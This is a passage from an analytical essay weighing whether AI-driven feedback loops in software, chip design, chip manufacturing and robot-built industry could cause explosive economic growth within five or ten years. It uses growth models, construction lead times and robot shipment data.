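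The 13 percent figure depends on a generous assumption about how tasks combine. Suppose AI does a fifth of all tasks. In the basic model, every doubling of the number of AI workers raises output by about 15 percent, even the hundredth. In reality, each doubling would add less than the last, because people couldn't keep up on the other four fifths of tasks. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also point out that the explosion might take many decades to become visible in an economy only just past the threshold. The 13 percent figure therefore gives little guidance on what will happen by 2031 or 2036. The finding that hardware research matters so much is more useful, because it means a company could add more to the combined loop by automating chip research than by automating an equal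 share of ordinary production.

### Buying chips with what AI earns

An AI company can use its revenue to buy more chips, so it doesn't have to design or make them. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run but does the work of an office worker could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. The company spends that money on more chips. With twice the computing power, it can run twice as many AI workers and also train better ones, so its revenue may more than double.

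Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their model. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires three contributions to total more than 1: the software loop, buying chips and data for training, and buying chips for research. Based on the staff productivity gains that Anthropic reported in spring 2026, the software loop contributes about 0.59. If that is right, the two kinds of purchases must together contribute more than about 0.41.

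Nobody has measured the economic contributions properly, and Cunningham and colleagues list five elasticities that someone would have to estimate first. 80,000 Hours reports figures that allow a crude estimate. The leading companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold. If the extra computing power were the only reason for the extra revenue, 1 percent more computing power would bring in about 1.2 percent more revenue, and the economic loop could accelerate without software improvements. But training algorithms were also becoming about three times as efficient each year. Attributing part of the revenue growth to those efficiency gains lowers the 1.2 to about 0.6.

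Even 0.6 would be enough to close the gap, but it is probably too high, because revenue also grows when people find new uses for existing AI. The calculation also assumes that chip purchases keep pace with revenue. AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, so they haven't had to pay for all their chips out of what they earn. If investors lost confidence, purchases could fall while revenue was still rising.

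One company can also buy more chips more easily than a whole industry can. Cunningham and colleagues say their economic loop can describe either a single AI firm or an entire economy, and that the single-firm version is plainly at work already. One firm that doubles its order may barely affect the price of chips, but if every firm does so, prices rise until someone builds more factories. The industry-wide loop therefore depends on chip production.

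The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this growth can't last, because larger projects take longer to build and investors unsure of the returns will want to see results from one project before they pay for the next. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, expect a shortage of skilled people to hold back chip manufacturing, and conclude that manufacturing growth alone is unlikely to provide more than $10^{36}$ calculations in total by 2034. That many would still be enough for ten million training runs of the size that Forethought assumes for human-level AI. The chip production loop would also remove the shortage of skilled people if AI and robots learned the work in time.

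The economic loop can also stop for lack of demand. 80,000 Hours imagines a point at which everyone already has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking every small decision, so another chip would earn less than it costs to make. It argues that the explosion would end there without robots to give AI physical work.

### What AI already does for chips

AI now helps design commercial chips. In early 2025, OpenAI began using its models to help design Jalapeño, its first custom chip. Its engineers estimate that changes the models proposed shrank the circuits in two of the chip's main calculating units by about 13 and 10 percent. Tests on manufactured chips confirmed that the changes worked.

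OpenAI has reported similar results with AMD, one of Nvidia's main competitors. OpenAI's model rewrote the code that describes the circuits of AMD's flagship graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. The new versions were up to 14 percent better than designs AMD had already optimised heavily, on a measure that combines power use, performance and area. OpenAI equates this with a year's progress in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing. This is better evidence than a benchmark score, because a mistake at that stage is expensive.

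But a gain of 14 percent is small next to the growth in the number of chips. Even if all of it became extra computing power on every AI chip in the world, it would equal only about six weeks of growth at the present rate. The feedback loop depends more on whether each new model can find improvements that the last one didn't find. OpenAI tested successive models on two small open-source processors, and its newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both. The models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one, but OpenAI points out that they may have gained speed by leaving out features that the tests didn't reward.

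Design software companies also sell AI agents, but the evidence for those is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* notes that all the reported speed-ups come from vendors or their customers, who measure different things against different baselines. In one of the more modest reports, Fujitsu told Synopsys that an agent had made it 10 to 30 percent more productive at writing circuit code, according to ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*.

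People still make the most important choices in chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that AI helps arrange circuits on a chip, write code and find faults, while human engineers decide what the chip should do and how it should work. Forethought's chip technology loop would require AI to take over those decisions, as well as the manufacturing research at TSMC and ASML, and none of these results show it doing that. The results are good evidence that the cross-link from AI to chips is above zero, but nobody has yet worked out whether it is closer to 0.2 or 0.5.

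### Links between separate companies

Several companies took part in this work. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI designed Jalapeño with Broadcom, and OpenAI's model used Synopsys software to check its changes to AMD's circuits. AMD can sell the improved processors to OpenAI's competitors. Synopsys is now training a chip-design model with OpenAI and has more than 50 customer projects under way with its own agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that those agents can work alongside customers' models and agents.

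Forethought expects the chip technology loop to depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Chip production would involve many more countries.

Divided ownership doesn't undermine the mathematics, because each entry in the matrix measures the strength of a link, regardless of who owns either end. The revenue loop even depends on trade, since someone outside the company has to pay for what its AI does. A single owner might make some links stronger, as SpaceX hopes to do with Terafab, or weaker, but the condition for acceleration would still be a dominant eigenvalue above 1.

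## How fast machines could build more machines

A chip factory needs steel, copper, machine tools and a great deal of electricity. If machines are to keep building chip factories without waiting for human workers, they also have to take over the industries that supply all this. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) both estimate that such an economy could double about once a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.

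Both estimates count from the point when AI can do human cognitive work, so they give no date for when the growth would start. Binder thinks current systems are not close to that point, and he writes that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had not shown much about how likely it is.

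### From AI managers to nanotechnology

In the first of Forethought's three stages, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, so that AI could advise each of them on the job and use what it learned to reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output |
|---|---|
| Average workers catch up with the best | about 2-fold |
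| Average firms catch up with the best-run | about 3-fold |
| Office workers move to manual work | about 2-fold |
| Together | about 10-fold |

Tenfold looks too high. The best firms may owe part of their lead to better workers, whom the first row already counts, and twice as many workers won't double output if they share the same machines. In the technical series behind his essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder considers a similar question and estimates a much smaller gain. A manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output than the average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes that AI could close only about a third of such gaps.

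The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. A network of factories would reproduce collectively, with each factory making parts for machines in the others. Forethought uses the productivity of existing factories to estimate how long the network would take to double. American manufacturing produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of its physical capital. If all of that value consisted of new factories and equipment, the physical capital would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

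As a check, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six labourers, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for construction raises the estimated doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management lowers it to about one year.

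The note's appendix ends with a doubling time of "a few years", longer than the one in its main text. The longer estimate seems safer, because the two-year figure is based on data, while cutting it to one year relies on a guess about how well AI would run a factory.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale. Small things take less time to build than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks. Before then, robots would get cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

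They also extend this trend from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to a hundred trillion, the number that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. By the end, the number of robots doubles in a few hours in the middle case and in less than a second in the fastest. The last result is absurd, and it shows that a cost trend is a poor guide a billionfold beyond the data.

### The fastest an economy can copy itself

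Binder starts from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. Here is an invented economy with two industries:

| | To make $100 of metal a year | To make $100 of machines a year |
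|---|---|---|
| Metal the industry uses up | $0 | $50 |
| Machines the industry must own | $200 | $100 |

Suppose this economy makes $100 of machines a year. The machine makers need $100 of machines and $50 of metal, and the metal industry needs another $100 of machines to supply that metal. So $200 of machines produces $100 of new ones each year. If the owners put all the new machines to work, the stock grows at a rate of 50 percent a year and doubles in about 17 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out every year, $20 of the $100 goes on replacements and the doubling time rises to about 21 months.

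No other way of dividing the machines can sustain faster growth. With more of them in the metal industry, unused metal piles up, and with more in machine making, the metal runs out. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the maximum growth rate for any number of industries. Let $x$ be the list of outputs and $g$ the growth rate. For each dollar of output, the matrix $A$ records the goods an industry uses up, $D$ its replacements for worn-out equipment and $B$ the equipment it must own. If nobody consumes anything, then

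$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

The maximum growth rate is the only $g$ that satisfies this equation with positive output in every industry. As with the software and chip loops, we find it by computing the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix. But here the growth rate is constant unless technology improves.

The equation has no term for human labour because it counts robots and computers among the goods. *Even if workers could live on air* (Vienneau, 2014) describes an economy with zero wages in which robots make robots, and the input-output table still gives a finite maximum growth rate.

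### What the American tables give

Binder applied this method to the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and added robots and computing. The doubling times below, in months, come from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants keep today's hours | Plants run day and night |
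|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 |
| The cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 |
| People consume about half of output | 36 | 26 |

The American economy takes decades to double. People consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces what has worn out, because there would be no one to staff extra factories.

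Consumption makes the biggest difference in the table. Binder's essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, but the technical series, which also includes delays and costlier mining, gives 26. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. If two countries started out equal and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. That argument is persuasive for an arms race, but less so for countries whose voters expect to share in the new wealth.

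If robots are cheap, they affect the result less than one might expect. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder claims in his essay that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but in his technical tables such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to 25 at today's working hours.

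Minerals are a smaller problem. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow overall growth. Copper is probably the most important constraint. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, miners dug ore with about 2 percent copper in 1900 and now dig ore with about 0.5 percent. An economy five times as large would have to use ore with only about 0.25 percent, and each tonne of copper would take about twice as much mining equipment. In an economy ten times as large, the ore's copper content would approach a threshold below which the copper is locked inside ordinary rock and takes at least a hundred times as much energy to extract. But aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses.

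Oil would run short much sooner. Building an economy five times as large would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would do terrible damage to the climate. In Binder's essay, an economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. In the technical series, the doubling time with solar panels and batteries is about 18 months, assuming plants run day and night and ignoring construction delays. But that calculation includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader who objected that this was far too little. If people also consumed half of the output, the solar economy would double about every three years, which would still be extraordinarily fast for a whole economy.

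### Getting there from today's economy

An economy growing at the maximum rate would be full of steelworks and machine shops. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output now and would be 17 percent at maximum growth. In the two-industry example, if $180 of the $200 of machines were in the metal industry and only $20 in machine making, the economy would at first make $20 of new machines a year instead of $100, and it would need time to correct the balance.

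*The AI Industrial Explosion* works out the fastest route from today's American economy to the fast-growing one, with consumption held at its present level. On that route, machinery and metal output double within months. Electricity output grows the slowest of the important sectors, because the sector is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry uses it. The number of robots rises from almost none to about 20 million in the first four years.

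An investment boom would come before abundance. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise, and more people might work in factories while the boom lasted.

The four-year figure holds under a fair range of assumptions. If plants run day and night, half of output is invested and new equipment takes six months to come into use, electricity doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With 30 percent invested and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. The size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little, because automated industry grows so quickly from its own output. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national income into automated industry, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent.

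But in the main model, a single planner makes every investment decision and starts on the day full automation becomes possible. Real investors would take time to believe in full automation, and early projects would go wrong. Binder accepts that these delays would add to the four years, but points out that industry may have shifted towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the period.

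### Factories designed for people

Binder's main calculation replaces each worker with a robot and leaves the rest of the factory unchanged, so it still includes things that only human workers need, such as lunches for miners. In the third part of the series, he removes these things, including offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This alone cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to between nine and ten.

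Binder then lets industries go back to older methods. Over the past seventy years, American manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive equipment, which raised output per worker but also the amount of capital used to make each tonne of steel. If robot labour were almost free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and less machinery could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five. He calculates that the maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. With old methods, shorter-lived equipment and better management, his central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

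At such speeds, construction delays take a larger share of the gains. Let $a$ be the growth rate without delays, and $\tau$ the time between producing a machine and putting it to work. The actual growth rate $g$ satisfies

$$g = a e^{-g\tau}$$

With a delay of half a year, an economy that would otherwise grow at a rate of $a = 1.0$ a year grows at $g = 0.70$. If better production methods double $a$ to 2.0, $g$ rises only to 1.13, an increase of about 60 percent.

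The estimate of four to eight months also assumes that AI eliminates the time companies spend on permits and other regulation. AGI does not guarantee this, since governments would still decide how long a permit takes. The yearly doubling needs fewer such assumptions and is fast enough for an industrial explosion.

### Moravec's paradox

All of these numbers depend on robots that can do what human hands do. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking through a cluttered room or picking up a cup, are hard for machines, while mathematics is comparatively easy for them.

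*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) presents a model of economic growth in which AI takes over a kind of work once the world has enough computing power to do all of it. In the paper's numerical example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and the world's computing power grows by 22 percent a year. AI can then do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92.

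The 92 years should carry almost no weight. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at $10^{22}$ calculations per second, but the example uses $10^{22}$ per year, which is about 1 percent of what a single eight-chip server in Binder's model can do. The growth rate is also far too low, since the actual rate is about 3.3-fold a year. The example errs in the other direction by including only about 500,000 workers. The table shows what happens when these inputs change:

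| Inputs | Years until AI can do the physical work |
|---|---|
| As published | 92 |
| Computing power per second instead of per year | 6 |
| Computing power growing 3.3-fold a year | 15 |
| Both of these changes | 1 |
| Both changes, with a billion workers | 7 |

The ten-million-fold gap is the largest that Bara's sources allow, and the ranges in the introduction would also permit a hundredfold gap. In the model, automation depends only on computing power, so the time needed to build robots and teach them skills is left out.

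Bara's figure for physical work raises a problem for Binder, though, because it is about 280 times the computing that Binder allows for a human brain. At today's prices, each robot would need about $4 million of servers to do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in 15 years instead of six weeks. That would rule out a fast industrial explosion until computing became much cheaper. Forethought reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. If both trends applied to robot control, they would close a 280-fold gap in about five and a half years.

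Binder answers the paradox by pointing to remote-controlled machines, which have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s and which surgeons now use to operate. He argues that the hardware can already do skilled work when something intelligent controls it, and that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control a robot needs. The record of remote-controlled machines is good evidence that robots don't need perfect hands. But people accept very expensive machines for radioactive waste and surgery, and a robot economy would need cheap, durable ones.

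The second point depends partly on how AGI is defined. If AGI must be able to do every remote job, including those that need fast physical control, Moravec's paradox delays AGI instead of slowing the growth that follows. AI that proves theorems and writes most of a laboratory's code may still be years from meeting Binder's definition.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

Factories are making humanoid robots much faster than a year ago, but the counts differ. *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (An ninh Thủ đô) reports that about 19,100 were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to the research firm Smart Analytics Global. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher total. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes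 a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. Smart Analytics Global and the Chinese report both put China's share at about 97 percent. An American build-out would therefore start with very few robots of its own, especially since the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid robots and their parts in July 2026.

On the lowest of these counts, shipments have been doubling about every six months, faster than the economy doubles in Binder's model. But production is starting from almost nothing, so this growth is weak evidence of an industrial explosion. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which factories could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030, but only if demand surged. Roughly speaking, 500,000 a year would be a successful new product, while 5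 to 15 million would be the beginning of an industrial explosion.

Industrial and commercial customers now take more than 70 percent of the robots, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, but An ninh Thủ đô reports that fairly few do work of economic value. The Chinese industry report claims that the robots are routinely used at scale. However, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes leading manufacturers as putting robots to work on trial factory lines.

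The best-documented factory trial took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. According to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*, robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts there in 1,250 hours over 11 months. Even if a single robot did all the loading, it averaged less than four hours a day. Working those hours, a $30,000 robot as fast as a person would take about nine months to earn back its price, compared with six weeks in Binder's example. That would still be a good investment, but loading parts is one repetitive task, and a robot economy would also need machines that can repair a furnace or wire a substation.

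Price is less of an obstacle for humanoid robots than battery life. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. The new version of Boston Dynamics' factory humanoid, Atlas, runs for four hours on a charge, so it could work around the clock only with frequent charging or battery changes.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes direct growth, in which ordinary factories turn out more robots, from replicative growth, in which robots help to make robots. It calculates that the number of humanoid robots would have to grow by 73.5 percent a year for 25 years to match the human population by 2050. Shipments are currently growing faster than that, but ordinary factories could in principle produce all those robots through direct growth alone, so shipment counts can't show whether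 an industrial explosion has begun. A better measure would be whether the human labour that goes into each new robot, including its suppliers' labour, is falling towards zero.

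## How many cycles fit into five or ten years

The fourth premise of the claim is that its feedback loops turn fast enough to meet the deadline. Toby Ord (2026), who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a loop's generation time, the time it takes to go round once, also determines what kind of growth is possible.

### Generation time and doubling time

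Doubling time depends on both how long a cycle takes and how much it achieves. A loop that doubles capability every year has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two years, but the second loop's generation time is twice as long. If $T$ is the generation time and each cycle multiplies capability by $m$, the doubling time is

$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2 m}$$

Doubling time can be much shorter than generation time if the gain per cycle is large enough. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that growth depended entirely on new chip factories, and each factory took four years to build, every generation of factories would have to produce about 40 times as much computing power as the last. Chip makers can delay the need for new factories by upgrading existing ones, which takes about two years.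 Epoch AI thinks upgrades may stop being enough once a single AI company wants around $300 billion worth of computing.

### What it takes to reach infinity

Real feedback loops move in steps, but the growth equations for AI research treat progress as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped with the next. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the howl gets louder in steps of that length. Most people wouldn't notice steps that short, but in AI development they can last months or years.

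Ord proves that growth in steps reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions both hold. The cycles must shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. Their combined gains must also eventually exceed any limit, even if each gain is smaller than the last.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the first cycle takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. Then 82 cycles fit into five years and more than 12,000 into ten, but an infinite number would still take infinite time, so growth would never reach infinity by any date, however much each cycle added. If the cycles shortened slightly faster, even tiny gains per cycle could be enough for growth to reach infinity in finite time.

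Any minimum length for a cycle therefore rules out infinitely many cycles in a finite time, and Ord thinks such a minimum very probably exists. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around its own model, while others take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print today's finest circuits. The fast loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes.

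A minimum cycle time could start to matter early. In the example from Chan and colleagues, where each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the last, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If training a new model still took three months, each model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the one before to keep up that pace. Improvements made after the main training run are faster and could provide some of the gains, but they seem unlikely to provide most of a 64-fold improvement every three months.

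Growth can be faster than exponential for a period without meeting either of Ord's conditions. If capability grew by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year. This would be true even if every cycle still took a month and the gains later ran out. In the standard equation, growth that keeps outpacing any exponential always ends at infinity, but that follows from the equation's particular form.

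Ord finds it plausible that growth in an intelligence explosion would speed up while AI shortened the cycles, settle into a much faster exponential once the cycles reached their minimum length, and then level off as the gains ran out. The theorem is therefore only a weak argument against an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, which doesn't require infinite growth. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce what used to be a decade of progress each year.

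### Solomonoff's model

The best-known example of shrinking cycles comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In Ord's simplified version, AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, when computing speed reaches infinity.

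A minimum doubling time completely changes the outcome. Each doubling in this model is one cycle, so the minimum also applies to the generation time.

| Shortest possible doubling | Doublings by year 5 | Total growth | Doublings by year 10 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 512-fold | 29 | about 540 million-fold |
| 6 months | 6 | 64-fold | 16 | about 65,000-fold |
| 1 year | 4 | 16-fold | 9 | 512-fold |
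| 2 years (no speed-up) | 2 | 4-fold | 5 | 32-fold |

With a six-month minimum, computers are 16 times as fast at year 5 as they would have been without the speed-up, and about 2,000 times as fast at year 10. With a one-year minimum, they are four times as fast at year 5, so someone who could measure progress only roughly might miss the effect then, but would be unlikely to miss it at year 10.

The timing in Solomonoff's equations also depends on spending. He assumed that human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years and that AI researchers speed this up in proportion to their numbers. If one year's spending at the starting price buys enough machines to match the whole computer science community, the equations reach infinity after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21. So a tenfold cut in spending moves the explosion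 from within five years to beyond ten. Solomonoff thought the infinities showed where his equations stopped being valid, but he still expected at least hundredfold growth in the 11-year case.

### Counting real cycles

Forethought's figure of about three months for training a leading model is probably too short for a full software cycle. Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, since a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) points out that the final run comes after a long period of running experiments, generating data and training models that the company never releases.

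Forethought gives only "many months" for new chip technology, so one to two years is a guess. A new chip factory typically takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Building the power supply takes about as long. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) allows two years to power an American data centre with solar panels and batteries, and about four with a gas plant, including the wait for a turbine. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts a new transmission line at four to eight years in advanced economies.

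The table counts how many complete cycles fit one after another, starting either in December 2026 or at the beginning of 2030.

| Cycle | Length | Start now, by end of 2031 | Start now, by end of 2036 | Start in 2030, by end of 2031 | Start in 2030, by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | 3 to 9 months | 6 to 20 | 13 to 40 | 2 to 8 | 9 to 28 |
| Put new chip technology into production | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 | 3 to 7 |
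| Build a solar plant with batteries | 2 years | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Build a gas power plant | 4 years | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Build a chip factory | 3 to 5 years | 1 | 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Build a transmission line | 4 to 8 years | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Each cycle is a generation of factories, and companies can build many factories in one generation. But a single generation isn't yet a feedback loop, and at typical construction speeds there is no time for a second by the end of 2031.

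A three-year delay limits chip factories much more than software. If the loops start in 2030, developers can still train two to eight generations of models by the end of 2031, but nobody can finish even one new chip factory. A factory that takes three years to build must be started by the end of 2028 to produce anything before that deadline. So even if AI takes over factory planning in 2029, people will have made most of the decisions about the chip factories of 2031.

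### Whether AI could shorten the cycles

Chip factories take much longer to build in some places than in others, so typical construction times can't be physical limits. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports estimates from Exyte, which builds such plants. A factory takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, where permits are slow and builders don't work around the clock. At Taiwan's speed, three generations of factories would fit into five years and six into ten.

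TSMC has already cut the time it takes to build a chip factory in Arizona from about three years to between 1.5 and two, according to a report described by TrendForce, a market research firm. The report attributes the gain to experience with local rules and with managing the project. AI could plausibly supply some of that knowledge from the start, and robots could work at night.

But even experienced builders take a long time to build a chip factory. A study of 635 factories built between 1990 and 2020, summarised by TrendForce, found an average of 682 days from groundbreaking to production. Japan's average was shorter, at 584 days, but still over a year and a half.

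Build times for data centres vary more. xAI built Colossus, the data centre for training its Grok models, in 122 days, while Epoch AI estimates that a typical project of that size takes about two years. For sites of a gigawatt or more, GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Companies can also pay to avoid the slowest steps. In the model by Newkirk and colleagues, connecting to the American grid takes 2.5 to five years. They value an hour of an AI chip's time at $2.40, so a year's delay at a data centre with 100,000 chips costs about $2.1 billion. Once they include the cost of delay, solar power with batteries and no grid connection is the cheapest option in 85 percent of American locations, although the electricity usually costs more than grid power.

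On-site gas plants save less time. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that waiting times for new turbines have reached five to seven years. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that on-site gas may not be faster, and that a data centre needs gas capacity 30 to 70 percent above its demand to have a reliable supply.

AI may be more useful for increasing the capacity of the existing grid. The IEA estimates that today's AI applications could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity if electricity companies adopted them widely. Companies can also adjust a power line's limit to suit the weather, which the IEA estimates takes one to two years to introduce. Both methods reduce the need for new lines, though neither speeds up their construction.

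For now, demand for AI is lengthening some of AI's own cycles. The IEA says a shortage of the memory that AI chips need will probably last until at least the end of 2027. Its *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures* reports that waiting times for power transformers and cables have almost doubled since 2021, though data centres are only one of the causes. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Epoch accepts that robots and AI-designed projects could reduce these delays, but calls this speculative and doesn't expect it to prevent a slowdown.

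Local decisions can take longer than construction. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives lead times of ten years for new data centres in Amsterdam and Tokyo, and lists agreement with the people affected as a crucial step. A council could still take a year to vote on a permit application that AI could prepare in an afternoon.

Halving the time it takes to build a factory looks achievable, since Taiwan already builds twice as fast as the United States. The evidence for a tenfold cut is much weaker. The savings in Arizona came from human experience, and it is not yet clear whether AI can add much to them.

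### What a five-year window can test

The software loop is the part of the claim that can best be tested in five years. If AI takes over most AI research soon, there will be time for at least six generations of models, enough to see whether the gains are getting bigger or coming faster. If that doesn't happen until 2030, there may be as few as two generations, and one unusually good or bad model could hide the trend.

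Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show how far growth will go. Ord points out that unless we assume a particular equation, a few years of measurements can fit both growth that keeps accelerating and growth that later fades. The choice of measure also matters, because METR's time horizon could in theory go to infinity if an AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it were still worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

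Two to five generations of chip technology could be enough to show whether AI helps engineers improve chips faster, but probably not whether the improvement is speeding up. Five years is too short to test whether new chip factories can set off an explosion. It is also too short to test most of the robot build-out, because electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time even on Binder's fastest route. Construction times are a better indicator in the meantime, because unless they fall, only two or three generations of chip factories will fit into ten years.

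## Whether slow steps limit the whole

Construction is only one of the steps that may stay slow while AI speeds up everything around them. The claim's fifth premise is that no such weak link limits the whole process. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, doubts this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrices are worth inverting, even though a computer can invert them almost instantly.

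### The arithmetic of weak links

Suppose a share $s$ of the work in a project doesn't speed up at all, and the rest goes $k$ times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

If two weeks of a ten-week project stay slow, $s$ is 20 percent. If AI does the other eight weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 weeks, a speed-up of about 3.6. At 100 times as fast, the speed-up is 4.8. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the two slow weeks would remain, so no value of $k$ can take the speed-up past 5. Cutting the slow work from two weeks to one would raise that limit to 10.

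*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Korea Times, 2026) uses the Manhattan Project as an example. Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost, while the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. However clever the physicists were, they would still have needed the plants. This is a good argument against expecting intelligence alone to transform industry, but the full claim is that robots would build the plants as well.

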